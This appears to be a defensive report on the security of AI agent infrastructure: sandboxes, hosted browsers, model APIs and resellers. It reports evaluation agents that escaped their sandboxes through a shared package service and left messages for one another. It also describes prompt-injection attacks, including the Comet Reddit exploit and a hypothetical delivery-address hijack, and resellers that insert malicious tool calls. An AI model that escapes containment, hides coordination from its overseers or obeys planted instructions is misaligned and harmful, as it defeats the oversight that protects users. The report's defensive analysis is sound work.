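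The April repair did not fully isolate Sandbox mode. Sonrai Security found that the sandbox can still send data to S3 storage that belongs to someone else. Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS can't know which storage each customer needs and new limits might break agents that already work. Sonrai recommends VPC mode, with a policy that lists the storage the sandbox may use. AWS gave much the same advice about name lookups. But customers must be able to configure a private network to use VPC mode, and Sandbox mode appeals mostly to customers who don't want to do that.

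### Vercel Sandbox

Vercel provides strong controls for the network and authority boundaries, but the customer has to turn them on. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, last updated in February 2026, a new sandbox has unrestricted access to the public internet. This default meets only half of Tuttle's own standard for a sandbox. A customer can instead block all outbound traffic, including name lookups, or allow only listed destinations.

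The firewall runs on the host machine, outside the microVM. This matters because agents often have full administrator rights inside a sandbox and could use them to switch off a firewall that ran there. When code in the sandbox opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the destination's name from the unencrypted opening message and checks it against the customer's list. It normally leaves the rest of the traffic encrypted. The customer can change the rules while the sandbox is running, for example to allow downloads during set-up and then close the network before the agent's code starts.

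Vercel can also keep credentials out of the sandbox. The customer gives a key to the firewall and names the service it is for. When code in the sandbox sends a request to that service, the firewall decrypts the request, adds the key, re-encrypts the request and sends it on. Because the key never enters the microVM, planted code can't copy it. But planted code can still send requests to the service, and the firewall will add the key to them, so a key that can change suppliers' bank details remains dangerous. Tuttle recommends keys with minimal permissions, and customers can limit a key to one kind of request at one address. Customers can also route requests through their own server, which applies business rules before anything goes out.

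From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered outsiders up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, to attack both the microVM and the firewall. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, presented the challenge as a response to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. Vercel works on the assumption that the code in a sandbox is fully hostile. The challenge excluded escapes from the container inside each microVM, because Vercel uses the container for convenience and counts only the microVM as a security boundary.

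Vercel's chief technology officer had already directed an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the microVM's kernel and built a virtual machine to test its ideas. It also wrote a fuzzer, a program that searches for flaws by feeding software unusual input.

The challenge produced one finding that Vercel rated critical. In *PwnEscape*, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai reports that a flaw in Linux's networking code let code inside a virtual machine take over the host. Yibelo's team found the underlying weakness within three days, and later achieved the full escape on its own system and in many other virtual-machine environments. The team also sent Vercel a separate report on a way past the network restrictions. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) says that Rauch confirmed the critical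 flaw on 3 October, and cites a reported payment of $50,000, the maximum for one report.

This outcome reflects well on Vercel's engineering. Yibelo saw no misconfiguration in the sandbox and describes it as hardened beyond the industry's normal standards. Yibelo's firm profited from the challenge and worked closely with Vercel afterwards, but it also had every reason to advertise any mistake by Vercel that it found. The outcome is less reassuring about microVMs in general, because the flaw was in Linux, which many sandbox companies use. A customer who moved from Vercel to a competitor could have been just as exposed. Vercel looked for other affected providers and notified them, which no customer could have done alone.

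On 12 October, the AI security startup AIR published another problem with the network boundary, a flaw in Vercel's network filter. Smalley (2026) explains in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that code in a sandbox could make an approved server pass data to a server the customer had not approved. AIR said that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but it could not rule that out.

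AIR also thought the flaw was old. If so, it was probably there during the August challenge, and two weeks of paid attacks did not lead to a fix.

### Is sandboxing enough?

The AIR flaw and AgentCore's open access to S3 have a common cause. An allowlist controls which server a sandbox contacts, but not what that server does with the data or who else can read it. The more useful an approved service is, the more likely it is to store files, forward messages or fetch pages for its users, and any of these can pass data to others.

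*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) examines what happens when sandboxed agents share a service. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, begins with the OpenAI agents that reached the internet from evaluation environments in 2026. The only outside connection they were allowed was to a service that supplied software packages. They broke through it and also used it to leave messages for one another. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that although these agents were in separate sandboxes, instructions that one agent left in the shared package store changed what others did.

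Green argues that ordinary agents connected by email, chat or shared documents have the ingredients of a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The ingredients are text that can hijack an agent and an agent that will pass that text to another. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent that writes a supplier's invoices and makes it add hidden instructions to them. The customer's agent reads the instructions and copies them into its emails to other suppliers, whose agents then read them. The instructions have spread without any code escaping a sandbox or any message going to an unapproved address.

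The evidence covers only parts of this chain. Green cites work by OpenAI's alignment researchers showing that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but knew of no real attack of this kind. The OpenAI agents also worked inside one company's systems, where they may have been more willing to trust each other's notes than an invoice agent would be to obey a supplier. Even so, the invoice firm can remove its agent's permission to send email. The agent has to read email from suppliers but doesn't have to send any, and without that permission it can't pass a worm on by email.

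### What the invoice firm still has to configure

The invoice firm's E2B sandbox starts with open internet access, but its Python needs the internet only to download a library for reading PDFs. The agent visits supplier websites through the hosted browser, and the firm's own software handles email and the accounting system. The firm can therefore close the sandbox's network before any invoice enters it:

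1. Start a new sandbox for each invoice, with access only to the package registry.
2. Install an exact version of the PDF library that the firm has already checked.
3. Replace the network rules with an explicit rule that denies all outbound traffic, including name lookups if the provider offers that.
4. Copy in one invoice and the matching order, but no passwords or keys.
5. Run the agent's code and collect the result.
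6. Destroy the sandbox.

The order matters because the invoice is both the confidential data and the most likely source of a planted instruction. If it arrives after the network has closed, the code has no approved server through which to leak data. The rule in step 3 has to be explicit because an empty update at E2B removes every restriction. Tuttle lists empty allowlists that fail open among the known ways to escape a sandbox. The firm could instead build the library into the sandbox image and never open the network.

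Using a new sandbox for each invoice prevents code from one supplier's invoice from remaining there when the agent processes another's. This takes some discipline, because providers allow long sessions and programmers like to reuse them. An AWS Code Interpreter session, for example, lasts 15 minutes by default but can run for up to eight hours.

These steps limit what the agent's code can do, but they don't prevent a hidden instruction from misleading the model, which reads the invoice through the model API before any code runs. A misled model can still misuse tools outside the sandbox, so the firm also has to restrict what those tools can do. The agent's key for the accounting system should let it draft payments, but not release them or change a supplier's bank details.

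If the invoice firm moved to AgentCore, it would also have to write its own role instead of accepting the toolkit's. AWS recommends using logs of the permissions an agent has used to work out which ones it needs, then setting a limit that later changes can't exceed. The firm's sandbox would need hardly any permissions, because the firm's software can copy the files in and out.

The gym agent's problem remains, because a key that allows draft payments to one supplier usually allows them to any supplier. The firm's own code should set the supplier before the model sees the invoice, show the agent only that supplier's orders, and take the bank account from the firm's records. If the invoice gives a different account number, the code should stop and alert an employee, even if the model gives a convincing explanation.

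## What does a developer entrust to a hosted browser?

A hosted browser, usually a version of Chrome, takes its commands over the network. When the invoice agent looks up an order, the model outputs a command, such as to open a page or click a button. The firm's software sends the command to the provider, whose machine loads the page and runs its code. The provider sends back the page's text or a screenshot, and the firm's software forwards it to the model API, which returns the next command.

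AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes two ways to send commands. Most go through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface that lets a program control Chrome directly. For print dialogs and other windows outside the page, the agent can move the mouse to given coordinates, press keys and take screenshots of the whole desktop. If the agent sends a key name the service doesn't recognise, the service does nothing but still reports success. Sessions have the same time limits as in AWS's Code Interpreter, and an employee can watch one live or take it over.

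### What passes through the provider's machine

Encryption between a website and a browser ends inside the browser, and a hosted browser runs on the provider's computer. Everything the agent sees or types is therefore readable on that computer, at least briefly, including prices, order histories, downloaded PDFs and the agent's login password. So are the cookies that keep the agent logged in.

The provider of a hosted browser can receive a user's password even when the model does not. In AgentBay, as Piao and colleagues describe it, the agent can pause at a login page while a person types the password through a live view of the browser. The model never receives the password, but the keystrokes go to a browser on Alibaba Cloud's machines.

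Recordings can also contain more than a customer expects. Cloudflare hides the contents of form fields in its session replays, but it also lets customers retrieve a recorded session's network traffic, including any available headers and payloads. Browsers send cookies in headers and usually send passwords in payloads, so a recording may contain a password even if the replay hides it.

### Saved logins

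A website remembers that someone has logged in by giving the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser returns with each request. Even on a site with two-step verification, a thief who steals the cookie needs neither the password nor the code from an employee's phone, because the cookie shows that somebody has already completed both steps. The site may not send a warning either, since nobody has logged in again.

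Stolen cookies have limits that stolen passwords don't. They expire, the website can cancel them, and changing the password may cancel them too. AWS notes that healthcare and financial portals often check whether a session still comes from the same internet address, which would stop some thieves. A stolen cookie is most useful to a thief on a site with two-step verification, long sessions and no address check.

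Browserbase normally starts each session with an empty browser profile. Customers who don't want to log in every time can save the profile, including its cookies, site data and saved form entries. According to Browserbase's *Contexts*, the company encrypts these saved profiles and keeps them until the customer deletes them. Browserbase also promises to destroy the virtual machine after each session, but this doesn't delete the saved profiles, so a firm that relies on that promise may not realise that Browserbase still stores its supplier logins.

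Browserbase's *Website authentication* recommends having a person log in once through the live view and reusing that login in later sessions. Two-step verification can then stay on, but the provider holds a valid login cookie. The same page suggests turning two-step verification off for internal tools, which is poor advice for any account that can order goods or show bank details.

The invoice firm should keep a separate saved profile for each supplier. Browserbase recommends this mainly for speed, but it also means that a stolen profile gives access to only one supplier account. The firm can also set a session to use the saved login without saving any changes to it.

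### A planted instruction on a supplier's website

Suppose a circuit board supplier lets customers post questions under its products. The invoice agent, already logged in, opens a product page to check a price. A stranger has used a "question" on that page to instruct automated purchasing systems to change the customer's delivery address to one the stranger provides. The agent opens the account page, changes the address and goes back to the invoice, and the supplier sends the firm's next order to the stranger.

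The browser's isolation worked throughout. The page's code stayed inside the virtual machine, and no password leaked. Every request went to the supplier's own website, which the agent was permitted to visit, so a list of permitted websites would not have helped.

| Step | Who could stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts the instruction | Supplier | Review customers' posts before publishing them |
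| The page's text reaches the model | The firm, or a provider that offers screening | Scan the text for instructions, although a scan will miss some |
| The model obeys the post | Model provider | Train the model to resist, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it |
| The agent changes the address | The firm | Use a supplier account that can only view orders |
| The website accepts the change | Supplier | Ask for the password again, or have an employee confirm by email |

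In August 2025 the browser company Brave demonstrated this kind of attack on Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for the user's Perplexity account, read the code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted the address and code in a Reddit reply. An attacker could have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

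That month Anthropic also published results for its Claude browser extension, from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025 it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different test, and still considered that a meaningful risk. Comet and the Claude extension run on the user's computer, but moving the browser to a provider's machine doesn't change the text the model reads. Goel likewise concludes that sandboxing limits the damage from prompt injection but can't prevent the injection on its own.

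Like Microsoft and Alibaba Cloud, AWS leaves this risk to the customer. Its *Prompt injection security*, written for customers of its model service Bedrock, states that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes a database command. Its recommended practices include parameterized queries, which protect databases by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no such separation, as David C points out, so customers can't fully carry out the duty AWS gives them. AWS offers a filter that detects some attacks, but the customer has to switch it on.

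### How the services differ

Browserbase and AWS offer much the same browser but differ in what they record, where they store it and how they restrict the agent. Browserbase's *Zero data retention (ZDR)* and AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* explain the recording rules. Browserbase's *Allowed Domains* and AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describe the limits on which websites the agent can visit.

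| | Browserbase | AgentCore Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Session isolation | One virtual machine per browser, destroyed afterwards | "Containerized" environment that resets after each session |
| Recording | On by default | Off by default |
| Where recordings go | Browserbase's storage | The customer's own S3 storage |
| Saved logins | Kept until the customer deletes them | Saved when the customer asks; the customer controls who can load them |
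| Limits on websites | Experimental list that checks only the main page | Firewall on a private network that the customer sets up |
| Duties stated for the customer | Follow websites' terms; keep its own logs if recording is off | Secure its data and applications; prevent prompt injection |

AWS's description of its isolation is less specific than Browserbase's, since "containerized" doesn't tell a customer whether each session has its own kernel.

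By default, Browserbase keeps a copy of what the agent did and saw. Customers on any plan can turn off logs and recordings for a session, but only Enterprise customers can have them turned off for the whole account. Without recordings, the invoice firm has less evidence after an attack, and Browserbase's support staff have nothing to examine. AWS's arrangement suits the firm better because the firm keeps the evidence and decides when to delete it. Cloudflare deletes recordings after 30 days.

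A replay can miss an attack. Cloudflare's replays leave out the contents of frames that a page embeds from other websites, so a planted instruction in such a frame could appear in the agent's screenshot but not in the replay. AWS says its session replay doesn't work in new windows that the customer's automation code opens.

Browserbase's domain list has a similar gap. It stops the agent from opening a page on an unlisted website, but doesn't check embedded frames, scripts or background requests. If a permitted page embeds a form from an attacker's server, an agent that fills in the form can send order details to the attacker without leaving the permitted page. AWS warns that its proxy setting, which routes browser traffic through a customer's server, doesn't guarantee that all traffic goes through it. For strict enforcement, it recommends a private network. The firewall there works outside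 the browser, so it can also check background requests, but the customer needs someone who can configure it.

Credentials can have domain limits too. Browser Use, another company that runs browsers for agents, shows in *Safety* how a developer can tie each password to a named website. This should keep an agent from typing a supplier's password into a lookalike site, although it wouldn't have prevented the change of address.

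### What a signature tells a website

Many websites try to block automated visitors, and hosted browsers have to get past those defences. A site can check a visitor's internet address or the browser name in each request, but AWS points out that bots can easily fake both. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures to identify bots and is based on drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body.

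The hosted browser signs each request with a private key. It adds to the request the signature, a list of the parts it signed, and the location of the matching public key. The website, or a security company working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed those parts of the request.

The provider often owns the signing key, so the signature identifies the provider and not its customer. With AgentCore, a site learns that a request came from AWS's service, but not that the invoice firm sent it. In *The age of agents* (Cloudflare, August 2025), Lee explains that Cloudflare created a separate category, "signed agents", for such traffic because end users direct it. The category includes Browserbase and Cloudflare's own hosted browser. Cloudflare's URL Scanner also uses that browser, but it has its own signature and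 qualifies as a "verified bot" because only Cloudflare directs it. Kernel, another hosted browser company, lets customers sign with their own keys, so a site can recognise the customer.

A signature of this kind can't show that a person authorised a particular request, even if someone authorised the agent in general. The agent's request to change the delivery address would have had just as valid a signature as its request to view an order. Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity* overstates what signatures show when it says that agents can prove they are "legitimate, human-authorized, and operating with consent".

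Signatures can still help a careful supplier. AWS says a site can block all bots, admit only signed ones, or limit signed ones to certain pages. The circuit board supplier could let agents view orders but reserve the address page for people. This works only if the site can recognise every agent. Cloudflare always identifies its hosted browser as a bot to sites that use its protection, but AgentCore's signing is off by default. Like session replay, it also doesn't work in new windows that the automation code opens.

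The supplier might instead require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs, before any change of address. Browserbase solves CAPTCHAs by default, except on its free plan. The invoice firm should turn this off so that the agent stops at a CAPTCHA and an employee decides whether to continue.

### Keeping browser commands away from the model

The invoice firm may not need to let the model control the browser. The firm only has to compare an invoice with an order, and an ordinary program can log in to the supplier's website, open the order page and copy the text. AWS's guide explains how to do this without a language model, using Playwright, a tool for scripting browsers.

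The model would then receive the text of the order but couldn't click anything. A planted instruction could still make the model misreport the order, so the firm would need its other checks on payments. But the instruction couldn't make the model change a delivery address or download old invoices, because the program would only open the order page.

The drawback is that the firm's programmer would have to write a script for each of a few dozen supplier websites and repair it whenever the site's layout changed. The firm could write scripts only for the suppliers that send the most invoices and have an employee look up the other orders by hand.

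## What can a developer know about the model behind an API?

A model API returns text, a model name and a token count. The provider supplies all three, so a developer has little independent evidence of which model answered or which safeguards checked the request. The invoice firm probably tested its agent with one model and one set of filters, and it relies on those results for months.

### Safety in the model and safety around it

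Some of a model's safety comes from training, when its maker teaches it to refuse certain requests and resist planted instructions. The results of this training are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the weights includes them. The provider adds other safeguards around the model. Classifiers screen prompts and answers, account monitoring looks for misuse across many requests, and rate limits cap how much a customer, or a thief with a stolen key, can send.

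Fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples) can remove its refusals. Ansari points out that controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. Moving unchanged weights to another company's servers keeps the refusals but loses the first provider's classifiers, which run outside the model.

Several clouds sell access to Claude, and the safeguards they add around it differ. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a classifier that checks requests for images of child sexual abuse. Google runs it in addition to the filters that Anthropic ships with its models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may automatically check for violations of its own terms and the model maker's, and may store or review prompts and outputs in limited circumstances.

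Microsoft's filtering is harder to work out. By default, Microsoft filters all models in its Foundry service except audio models for prompt injection and for content such as violence and self-harm, and customers can configure the filters for each deployment. But an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site refers customers who use Claude in Foundry to Anthropic's documentation for questions about harmful-content screening. This leaves it unclear whether Microsoft's prompt-injection filter covers Claude, so a developer would have to ask or send a test prompt.

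Sources also disagree about where content goes after the safeguards flag it. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that customers can choose a version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for some Claude models. It says Anthropic operates this version and keeps flagged content on Azure for its own review. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure. A firm with strict rules about where its data goes should have its contract specify where flagged content may be sent and stored.

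A reseller adds another company to the chain by receiving requests at its own address and forwarding them to a model provider. Researchers also call resellers relays or routers, and they use "shadow APIs" for those that hide where their access comes from. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a reseller typically picks one of its own provider accounts for each request. The provider therefore monitors the reseller's account, where many customers' requests are mixed together, and can't easily single out the invoice firm's agent.

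| Where the developer buys the model | Safety from training | Classifiers | Account monitoring and rate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its maker | Present | The maker's | The maker's, applied to the developer's own account |
| Through another cloud | Present | Often the maker's, sometimes with the cloud's added | The cloud's, though the maker may review flagged content |
| Through a reseller | Present if the reseller really uses the named model | Depends on where the reseller sends the request | The reseller's, and the provider's for the reseller's account |
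| From a host of open weights | Present unless someone has trained it away | The host's, if it has any | The host's, if it has any |

### How a model can change while the developer does nothing

Many providers offer a model under both a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and an undated name, which the provider can switch to a newer version. A developer who uses the undated name may therefore get a model they never tested. Using the dated name prevents this until the provider retires that version and the developer has to switch to another.

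Routing can also change which model answers a request. A provider may send a request to a fallback model, as Anthropic does after some refusals, and a reseller can choose a different source for every request. Providers can also change the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

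It can be hard to tell when a host has quantized a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, against 78.2% for the original. A smaller Llama model lost more, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. Neither test measured whether compression weakened the models' refusals, so a developer would have to test that separately.

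### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three faults in the company's systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although Anthropic had not changed the models.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for a version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had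 at least one misrouted message.

The second fault, a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, began on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters and code could contain syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The third fault came from a flaw in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this. On TPUs, the compiler flaw sometimes made that method discard the most probable token. A December 2024 workaround for a different problem had hidden the flaw until late August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying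 cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, thought it had probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests, and switched to an exact method.

Detection was slow for several reasons:

- Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
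- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they could not easily examine the bad answers.
- Three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, which looked like random variation.
- Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's routine change.

*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began. Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025) quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said the Sonnet 4 fault affected "a small percentage" of requests. This was true for most of August, but customers who read the notice would not have guessed that the figure had reached 16%.

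The faults affected customers very differently depending on who sold them the model. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud, and neither cloud had the other two faults. Firms that bought the same model directly from Anthropic were worse off that month, though nothing suggests that this would be true of the next fault.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks that each part of a program works). Anthropic also stated that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, but customers can't check this from outside.

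### A statistical test of which model answered

A developer can't identify the model behind an API by asking its name. When Cai and colleagues gave three other models a system prompt that began "You are LLaMA", the models usually identified themselves as LLaMA. Comparing answers word for word doesn't identify the model either. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, the same model gave different answers on different companies' servers because of differences in hardware and software.

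Auditors send the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution over possible answers.

Suppose the invoice firm asks the API and the trusted copy the same hard question five times each. The trusted copy is right all five times and the API only once. If the same model produced all ten answers, each of the 252 ways to split them into two groups of five would be equally likely. Six of the ten answers are right, so only 6 splits put five right answers in the trusted group. Another 6 put five in the API group, an equally large gap. The probability of a gap this large, if the model is the same, is therefore 12/252, or about 4.8%.

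This is just below the 5% limit that researchers often use, so the firm would have some reason to suspect a difference. But an honest API would trigger a false alarm in up to one test in twenty, so the firm would need to ask many more questions before accusing anyone.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this idea to free text, which has no right answer to count. They compare two answers token by token and count the positions where they match. Then they calculate:

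*average matches between two trusted answers + average matches between two API answers − 2 × average matches between one of each*

If pairs of trusted answers share 20 positions on average, pairs of API answers share 22, and mixed pairs share 15, the result is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. For identical models, it should be close to zero. Shuffling the labels many times, as in the example above, shows how often chance would produce a result as large as 12.

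In simulations, this test typically caught compression or watermarking 77% of the time, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, including all of Perplexity's. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the real Llama as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of Gao's co-authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and Together did not see the results before publication.

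### Audits since 2025

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could pass such tests. The simplest trick is to use the cheap model for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, Gao's test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to tell compressed models from the originals by their writing were right about half the time.

A strict test also wrongly flags hosts that use the right model, because hosts choose different settings for randomness, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to allow for these differences. It measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the individual answers that remain very unlikely. A different host setting tends to shift every answer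 a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that don't fit the claimed model.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. Gao's test, recalibrated to allow for the same honest variation, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the settings where Mei and colleagues tried it. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer, the new test detected it at most 7% of the time on long answers. Endpoints serving heavily compressed models also passed on short answers. A host that openly added its own system prompt failed most audits, so failing is weak evidence of fraud. The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't audit Claude or GPT.

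For closed models, an auditor can use the official API as the trusted copy. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where even its wrong answers are consistent. It found that 7 of 28 endpoints did not match their references, and an audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the model's tool choices instead of its text, which is closer to what the invoice firm needs to know.

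A model's maker can also check other companies' deployments of it. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, has a tool for this called Kimi Vendor Verifier, according to *Broken on Arrival* (2026). The maker is well placed to check because it has the original model and its reputation suffers when a host serves a poor copy. However, the tool covers only Kimi models.

### Resellers

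Resellers have the worst record. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 resellers, or "shadow APIs", in use in 187 academic papers. They examined three closely, and 11 of 24 endpoints failed a test of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical questions through the official API and about 37% through the three resellers. Some endpoints produced less harmful output than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harm. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing.

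Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so price is only a rough guide. One full-price reseller of Opus 5 got 97 of 125 answers right, while the official API got 121. The reseller's answers mentioned disabled tools, which suggests that it had given the model instructions meant for a coding program, so it may still have used the real model.

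Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. Either they had added hidden instructions or they counted tokens differently, and customers can't tell which. At least one reseller billed customers for the extra tokens. For an agent, hidden instructions would be a more serious problem than the extra cost, because they could change how the model treats the customer's own rules.

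Four resellers also returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them. The calls were to a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared in a second round of tests, but a real agent might have carried out a more dangerous call. The invoice firm's software should therefore check every tool call against its own list of permitted actions, whatever instructions it sent to the API.

A reseller can read and alter everything that passes through it, including tool calls. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the reseller decrypts each request before forwarding it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports a survey by Liu and colleagues in which 9 of 428 routers inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials sent through them. Even an honest operator can run compromised software, such as the malicious releases of the LiteLLM gateway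 in March 2026.

Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, which doesn't contradict Liu's survey. If 9 in 428 routers are malicious, a random group of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Wu's requests also carried no real secrets and ran no tools, so they gave an attacker little to steal.

The invoice firm has no good reason to use an unofficial reseller, because at 2,000 invoices a month the saving is unlikely to justify letting a stranger read every invoice and rewrite the agent's actions.

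### What the tests miss

Tests of this size can't rule out rare behavior. If a fraction *r* of responses is malicious, the probability of seeing none in 3,332 is (1 − *r*)^3332. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.09%, so Wu's result is compatible with any rate below that. For the invoice firm, a rate of 0.09% would mean nearly two malicious responses a month at one response per invoice. The calculation assumes that responses are independent and that the screening would have caught every insertion, and both assumptions would fail if an attacker acted only when a request mentioned a bank account.

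A result can also go out of date within weeks. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests after 11 to 18 days, and 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these were borderline cases, but one reseller of GPT-6 Astra went from matching the official API to scoring 25 percentage points below it. According to some of its answers, nobody had yet won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, which suggests that an older model had produced them.

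Frequent testing helps developers detect changes to a model, and it can be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proposes testing with prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model shifts those odds. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. It shows that the model has changed, but the developer still has to find out whether the change affects safety.

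Providers may also recognise a test. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, send the matches to the advertised model and send the rest to a cheaper one. A provider can easily recognise fixed public test questions, but would find it much harder to pick out old invoices used as tests and sent at irregular times among the day's real ones.

All of these audits need a trusted copy of the model. A firm that buys Claude from Anthropic doesn't have one, because Anthropic's API is itself the reference. Unless the provider offers hardware evidence of what is running, the firm can only compare the API's current answers with earlier ones.

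The firm could rerun 50 old invoices every week, some with planted instructions, and compare the results with the correct ones. This would probably reveal a new model version that obeys planted instructions more often. It would be much less likely to detect a fault like Anthropic's first one. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of the 50 test invoices did, and a misrouted invoice might still get the right answer. For faults that rare, the firm has to rely on checks that run on every invoice, such as comparing the bank account on the invoice with the one in the firm's records.

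## How does a compromised supplier reach an agent?

When the invoice firm rents a sandbox, it trusts the sandbox company, which in turn trusts a cloud provider, the makers of its software and the apps its employees use. The firm therefore relies on these suppliers too, often without knowing they exist. This is called transitive trust. The firm can examine a provider before signing a contract, but it can rarely examine the provider's suppliers, and some audit reports leave them out.

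Software packages have especially long chains of this kind, because most packages need other packages to work. Installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to a measurement by Zimmermann and colleagues cited in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026).

A supplier's security problem can reach an agent in three ways. An attacker can put malicious code in a package or tool, or steal access that somebody granted to a connected service. Third-party software that enforces one of the agent's boundaries can also have a flaw. AI companies experienced all three between March and July 2026.

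### Malicious code in a package: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface. Some agent frameworks include it, so a developer may have LiteLLM installed without choosing it. LiteLLM's developers relied on Trivy, a security scanner, to check their code.

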